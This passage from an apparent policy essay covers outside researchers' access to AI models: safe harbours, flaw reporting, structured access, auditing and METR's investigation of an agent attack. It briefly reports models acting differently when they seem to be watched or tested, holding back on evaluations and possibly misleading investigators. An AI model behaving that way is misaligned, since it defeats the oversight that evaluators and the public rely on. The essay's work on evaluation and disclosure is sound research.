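HackerOne runs programmes through which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws, often for a reward. On 20 January 2026 it published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it, grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if others bring claims. The promise covers only AI systems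 that the company owns or controls.

The framework meets Longpre and colleagues' main condition, since a company may not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted research practice. A company also cannot withdraw protection from work already done under the framework. But HackerOne's explanation of the framework describes no appeals process for suspended accounts. The framework would give the student most of the legal safe harbour but only part of the technical one.

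HackerOne has not named any company that has adopted its AI safe harbour framework. Its announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and Uber as customers, but being a customer does not mean a company has adopted it. Companies that do get a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can check before they start testing. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Turning on the AI version by default too would probably increase adoption more than another open letter would.

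### Getting a report to the right people

Researchers protected by a safe harbour still have to work out whom to tell about a flaw. One jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and there is little evidence that developers pass reports of jailbreaks to their competitors. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper led by Longpre, proposed standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes that accept every kind of flaw and include a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected.

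FLARE-AI, which appeared in June 2026, is a working version of the reporting system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting channels and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One OpenAI form had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Only three of the channels accepted anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on images of child abuse. Many AI researchers did not know the companies' channels existed.

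A researcher using FLARE-AI answers at least six questions, plus others that depend on the answers, and can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. If the flaw involves child abuse images, the system directs the researcher to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The student could use FLARE-AI to warn other companies whose chatbots might have the same leak, but it would not restore her accounts or stop a lawsuit.

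### Impostors and dangerous details

Companies have good reason to suspend accounts, since an attacker and a safety researcher may type the same request. An attacker could also claim to be doing research in order to be protected by the safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses that protection, so a safe harbour leaves attackers no better off.

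This is a good defence of the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine what someone did, and fear of a breach-of-contract suit from an AI company deters few criminals. The defence is less convincing for the technical safe harbour. If a company leaves an account open while a supposed researcher extracts instructions for making a virus, a review a month later comes too late. To address this, the proposal would have researchers register through trusted institutions, which would stop most impostors but also exclude some honest people who work alone.

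How strictly a company checks researchers should depend on how dangerous their tests are. For tests of bias, plagiarism or leaked data, the company could skip vetting and rely on an appeal afterwards, because an impostor would gain little from them. For tests involving biological weapons or advanced hacking, it has good reason to vet people first, provided someone independent can review a refusal. Longpre and colleagues accept that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more evidence, and nobody has yet published a comparison of misuse at companies with and without safe harbours.

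Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. In ordinary software, a 90-day delay before publication usually gives the company time to repair the flaw before anyone else learns of it. A jailbreak may be harder to repair because it exploits behaviour the model learned in training, and one company's repair doesn't protect other companies' models. A collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, although each organisation that receives a report still has to protect it.

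Researchers can limit the danger by publishing what they found without the exact prompts. Several of the studies that the Copyright Office reviewed similarly shortened harmful answers or printed only a few examples. Leaving out the prompts makes the results harder to check, so a researcher could give the full prompts to a few independent reviewers. The proposal's 90-day period is a sensible default for most flaws, including the student's, but too rigid for a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons on several models. In that case, the researcher should disclose that the flaw exists on schedule, to keep pressure on the companies to fix it, but withhold the method until they have.

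## Access granted by companies, auditors and governments

With a safe harbour, the doctoral student could keep testing the chatbot, but she would still see only what any customer sees. To learn more about a closed model, she would need the company to give her more access. Researchers call such arrangements structured access, in which the provider chooses the users and decides how much they see and on what terms. If structured access could let researchers do what published weights let them do now, restricting open models would hinder research much less.

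### What each kind of access can answer

If a researcher uses an ordinary account to test whether a closed model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and the model refuses to answer, she learns something about its safeguards but little about its capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the kinds of further access she could ask for, each of which would help answer a different question.

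| Access | What she could find out |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether a customer can get dangerous help from the product as sold |
| A "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests | What the model knows once refusals are out of the way |
| Reasoning traces | Whether a wrong answer was a real failure, or the model noticed the test and held back |
| Probabilities of each possible next word | How likely a dangerous answer is, even if it hardly ever appears |
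| Fine-tuning | What someone could get out of the model by retraining it |
| Internal values | Whether the model has abilities or hidden triggers that no question has brought out |
| Training records | Whether the training data included dangerous material, and what the developer did about it |

The probabilities matter because dangerous answers can be rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, a researcher who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). With the probabilities, she can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is by multiplying together the chances of each word in it, without waiting for the answer to appear. But the same figures can help a competitor work out the model's size and design, so companies have a reason to withhold them.

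Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. The lowest gives evaluators the model's answers and reasoning, with and without safeguards. The middle level adds fine-tuning and word probabilities, and the highest adds the internals and a detailed account of the training data. They think frontier companies could safely offer the middle level now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Until companies offer such access, structured access can't replace open weights for interpretability research. It also doesn't let anyone repeat an experiment after the company retires the model.

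Invited researchers can, however, study unreleased models, read the company's own test results and talk to the people who built the system, none of which they could do with weights alone. For example, nobody could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face by downloading an open model.

Invited testing is also a poor substitute for uninvited testing. Because the company knows who the invited testers are, they can't find out whether it would notice an unknown user splitting a harmful task across several accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that special treatment would spoil such a test. Models may also behave differently for invited testers. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on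 average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Some testers should therefore use ordinary accounts, and those testers need safe harbours.

### Who gets in

| Route | Who gets in | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who is left out |
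|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company programmes | Assessors the company invites and researchers whose applications it accepts | The company, in fees or free credits | The company, for tests before release | Anyone it does not choose |
| Identity-checked models | Vetted organisations in certain fields | Usually the user | Depends on the provider's terms | People without an institution, and most other fields |
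| IVOs | Firms that a government licenses or recognises | Usually the developer | The law or the contract | Researchers outside those firms |
| Government evaluators | Officials and their contractors | Taxpayers | The agency, often after talks with the company | Almost everyone else |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified outside evaluators | The developer, which must give free access after release | The evaluator, usually after a short delay | Anyone who cannot meet the security and qualification rules |

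Company programmes admit the widest range of people, but the company sets the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its terms for outside assessors. OpenAI offers all of them money or free use of its models, and payment never depends on the result. Before releasing GPT-5, it let testers in biology and cybersecurity try versions with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning. In return, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI approves their publications.

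OpenAI describes this approval as a check for accuracy and confidential information. The contract excerpts it published are broader. One requires written approval before any publication, lists no grounds for refusal, and treats results from unreleased models as confidential. Another lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. If testers found that an unreleased version was dangerous and OpenAI shelved it, they might have to keep quiet about it for two years or longer.

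OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered free credits to safety researchers who apply. The credits let a student with no budget run many queries, but they give her no more access to the model than a paying customer has.

Identity checks let a provider offer a less restricted model to only some users. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to the public. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement. A hospital's security team might get answers from Mythos that Fable's safeguards would block. A social scientist who studies persuasion or a skilled hobbyist with no employer might not qualify.

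IVOs would have far more access. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official license these firms and would require each of the very largest developers to retain one. The IVO could examine unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. It could subcontract specialised work, so a university biologist might take part, but she would have no right of access of her own. The developer would choose its IVO. Apart from the licence, the only check on that choice in the summary is a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

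The six companies that signed the White House accord have even more freedom in choosing their auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An auditor that a company hires by the end of December could be thorough or superficial. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to show how thorough an audit is. At the lowest level, the best anyone achieves today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

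Governments can have more leverage than private evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have given Britain's AISI and America's CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for ways to get past them. AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It publishes more than other government evaluators, but outside researchers still can't repeat most of its tests.

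Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models for evaluation, although it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These powers may matter less than having the staff to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as "thinner still". The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they wanted the unit to have 100 staff, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

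### The European Code's terms

The Code of Practice gives outside evaluators the best terms on paper. A company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators assess any model with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company is exempt if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and found none. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include reasoning traces, internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

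Evaluators have often had much less than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the British non-profit Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. The drawback of a 20-day period is that the developer may change the model in that time and release something rather different from what the evaluators tested.

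The Code also requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. A company may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections are close to a safe harbour, but they cover only the evaluators a company admits.

There is still no settled standard for who counts as a qualified evaluator. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified evaluators should be. A strict standard would keep out incompetent firms, and probably also researchers who work alone. As of January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the Code, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

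Every kind of granted access is especially hard for foreign researchers to get. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which writes evaluation standards, are in the United States or Britain. Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad, and American export controls and investment reviews can block access from China. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported no known outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. By contrast, a researcher in Nairobi can download Ai2's Olmo or Alibaba's Qwen without asking permission.

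### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of what invited outsiders can do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher were originally to spend two days at OpenAI, working from about 285 records of what individual agents had done. After they told OpenAI that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 records, and they substantially revised their report. Under the original plan, they would have seen about a fifth of those records.

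METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company had investigated the attack or whether its planned repairs would work. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could describe the terms of its visit, and it stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those the text mentions.

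With six days and records that ran to millions of words each, METR had little choice but to use an OpenAI model to analyse most of the material. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the same model had taken part in the attack. This is a serious weakness, and METR accepts that it can't rule out that the model misled it.

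METR took no fee, only free use of the model. But it admits in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgment calls when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators are this frank, but any that need a company's permission for their next test face similar pressure.

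People who were not given access learned less. Rep. Casar requested logs from OpenAI, which referred him to METR's report and other documents. In September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained to OpenAI that the company had not released the logs.

Amodei's plan from September would make such visits permanent. Outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with about the same access as its own risk teams, and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact secrets, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. Krywko asked two experienced outsiders about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he feared that auditors with a desk and a badge would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise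 them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo's two points conflict, because auditors need to work closely with staff to learn what they know, but that closeness may make them lenient towards the company. Replacing the auditors every year or so might help, but new people would repeatedly have to be trained.

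### The dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to staff also carries a risk for them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but did not publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR.

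*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accounts of all three. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

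The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what its employees tell outsiders, including evaluators who also work with its competitors. Wang's account also makes it less likely that METR was the reason for all three dismissals. But OpenAI has not explained what Korbak did wrong, and employees now have reason to be careful about how frankly they answer auditors. OpenAI could reduce that worry without reopening the three cases if it agreed in advance with each evaluator, in writing, on what staff may share.

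### Making access less dependent on the company

When a company chooses its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. A regulator could make the choice instead, perhaps at random, as Anthropic has suggested. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding a body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Both ideas need a regulator that can tell good auditors from bad ones and is safe from political pressure. Auditors are also scarce. Only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier models, and METR has at most about 50 of them, so withdrawing one firm's accreditation could leave nobody qualified to test for a particular danger.

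The same shortage makes it hard to keep evaluators independent of companies. Two contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. A mandatory gap between auditing jobs and company jobs would reduce conflicts of interest but also discourage some good people from becoming auditors.

Pooled funding would remove the direct payment from a company to the firm that judges it. If each of the six companies in the White House accord paid $20 million a year into a common fund, the fund would have more to spend than AISI. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* found little evidence on how well these arrangements work and recommends none of them yet. METR's experience suggests that money is the smaller part of the problem. It had refused a fee but still felt pressure to keep OpenAI's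 goodwill, because the company could decline to invite it again.

A legal minimum of access would weaken evaluators' incentive to soften their reports. If the law required a company to give any accredited evaluator 20 business days of access, a helpful-only version of the model and its reasoning traces, an evaluator could publish a harsh report and still test the next model. METR has asked for independent investigations to become routine after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would have to spend staff time on security and supervision, and some would offer no more than the minimum. Legislators would also have to revise the requirements as testing methods changed.

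A right to publish would do most for the public, which otherwise learns only what the company approves. The right can't be absolute, because a report might contain instructions for a weapon or a way past a safeguard. The Code's limit of 30 business days is a reasonable default, with someone other than the company deciding on longer delays. A dispute would still take time, and a warning published after release may be too late. Evaluators can at least state whether the redactions matter, as METR has, which takes little effort, though readers have to trust them.

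Secure research facilities could extend the deepest level of access beyond a handful of firms. Statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse confidential records in a guarded room and take away only results that staff have checked. An AI company, or a public body that held a copy of the weights, could let interpretability researchers work on a closed model in the same way, without letting them take the weights away. They would need to pass a background check and perhaps travel, which would exclude many foreign and unaffiliated researchers. Software for doing this remotely exists, but it is still too slow and awkward for very large models.

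Public computing would help people who have a model's weights but can't afford to run it. Renting the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $92,000 a month at $2 an hour each. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers based in the United States free computing time, some of it from companies. California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature provides the money. Both could let a university study a large open model without asking its developer. Because they wouldn't give anyone access to closed models, they would be much less useful to safety researchers if the best open developers stopped releasing weights.
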